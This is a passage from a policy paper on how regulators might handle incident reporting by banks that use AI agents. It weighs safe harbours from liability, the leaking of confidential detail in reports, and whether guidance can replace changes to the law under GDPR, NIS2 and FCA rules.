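Early reports are often wrong. A bank might tell a regulator on Monday that outsiders had seen 3,000 customer records, then discover on Thursday that nobody had opened the file. By then customers may have started to sue, and their lawyers may ask for the report. Even an accurate report can lead to a fine. A careful lawyer may therefore advise the bank to interpret its reporting duties narrowly and write as little as possible.

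The usual proposal is a safe harbour, which GovAI wants regulators to try. IAPS suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it also proposes that developers pay a deposit and recover it in stages if they participate in good faith. Two Indian policy documents also separate reporting from punishment. One sets out plans for a national AI incident database in which reports carry no threat of a penalty, and the other recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach" for financial firms.

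Broad protection would be unfair to the people an agent has harmed. If a bank could avoid responsibility for case C by reporting it, the 3,000 customers would bear the harm so that the regulator could learn from it. Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because the two aims call for different designs. A narrower safe harbour would stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence but leave customers free to prove their case by other means. It would give the bank less reason to report, but that seems acceptable because customers would keep their rights.

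Detailed reports can also leak. An agent's logs may contain customers' data, passwords and the bank's security arrangements. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a more unusual risk, that someone could attack a company mainly to make it file a required report that reveals confidential information. Publishing only combined figures does not fully solve this, because a competitor could file carefully chosen reports and work out what the others contained.

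The main proposed remedy is to separate the evidence a company keeps from what it discloses. The bank could keep full logs and send the regulator a form with fixed categories and little free text. Each category would have to be broad enough to include several incidents, or readers could guess which bank was involved. The category "Agent error, payments" would protect the bank in case A, but it would give the supervisor almost no information about why the agent paid twice. Supervisors could ask for the details privately in serious cases and publish only the categories.

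### Would clearer guidance be enough?

Many existing duties, from the GDPR's to the FCA's Principle 11, are already broad, so regulators could leave the law alone and explain how it applies to agents. The argument for this approach is that banks mainly lack examples. The EDPB uses fictional data breaches to show companies how to assess incidents such as a stolen laptop or a misdirected email. A similar set could cover an agent that copies files to the wrong workspace or obeys a hidden instruction. Regulators could write these examples in months and update them as agents change, and firms would have no new forms or deadlines.

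Guidance can have force in finance. Schwab and colleagues classify 15 of the 21 AI provisions they found in financial guidance as enforceable in practice, although none creates a statutory duty. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect the supervisor to ask about it at their next meeting. Clear examples in guidance would probably settle most disputes about case C, and about whether a hijacked agent gives an attacker "access" in case B.

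Non-binding guidance, such as the European Commission's broad reading of "serious incident", is weaker when a company has a strong reason to resist it. American car manufacturers have exploited vague rules. In investigations that Wei and Heim describe, manufacturers denied that problems were safety defects, and one later recalled cars for the same problem.

Sometimes only a change in the law can close a reporting gap. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, so companies did not report them even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. A 2023 study found 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches in states that closed this loophole.

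Guidance also cannot lower a threshold that legislators wrote into the text. Whatever examples regulators published, 90,000 euros of duplicate supplier payments would not be a material disruption under the US banking rule. Whether guidance would be enough for case D depends on the country. The FCA could publish an example of false forms under Principle 11 without changing any rule, but the EU would probably have to amend NIS2, which limits the reporting duty to incidents that affect a company's own services. Even then, the bank would be reporting to its own authorities, and the organisation that received the forms might go on treating them as genuine unless the amendment also required the bank or the authorities to tell it.
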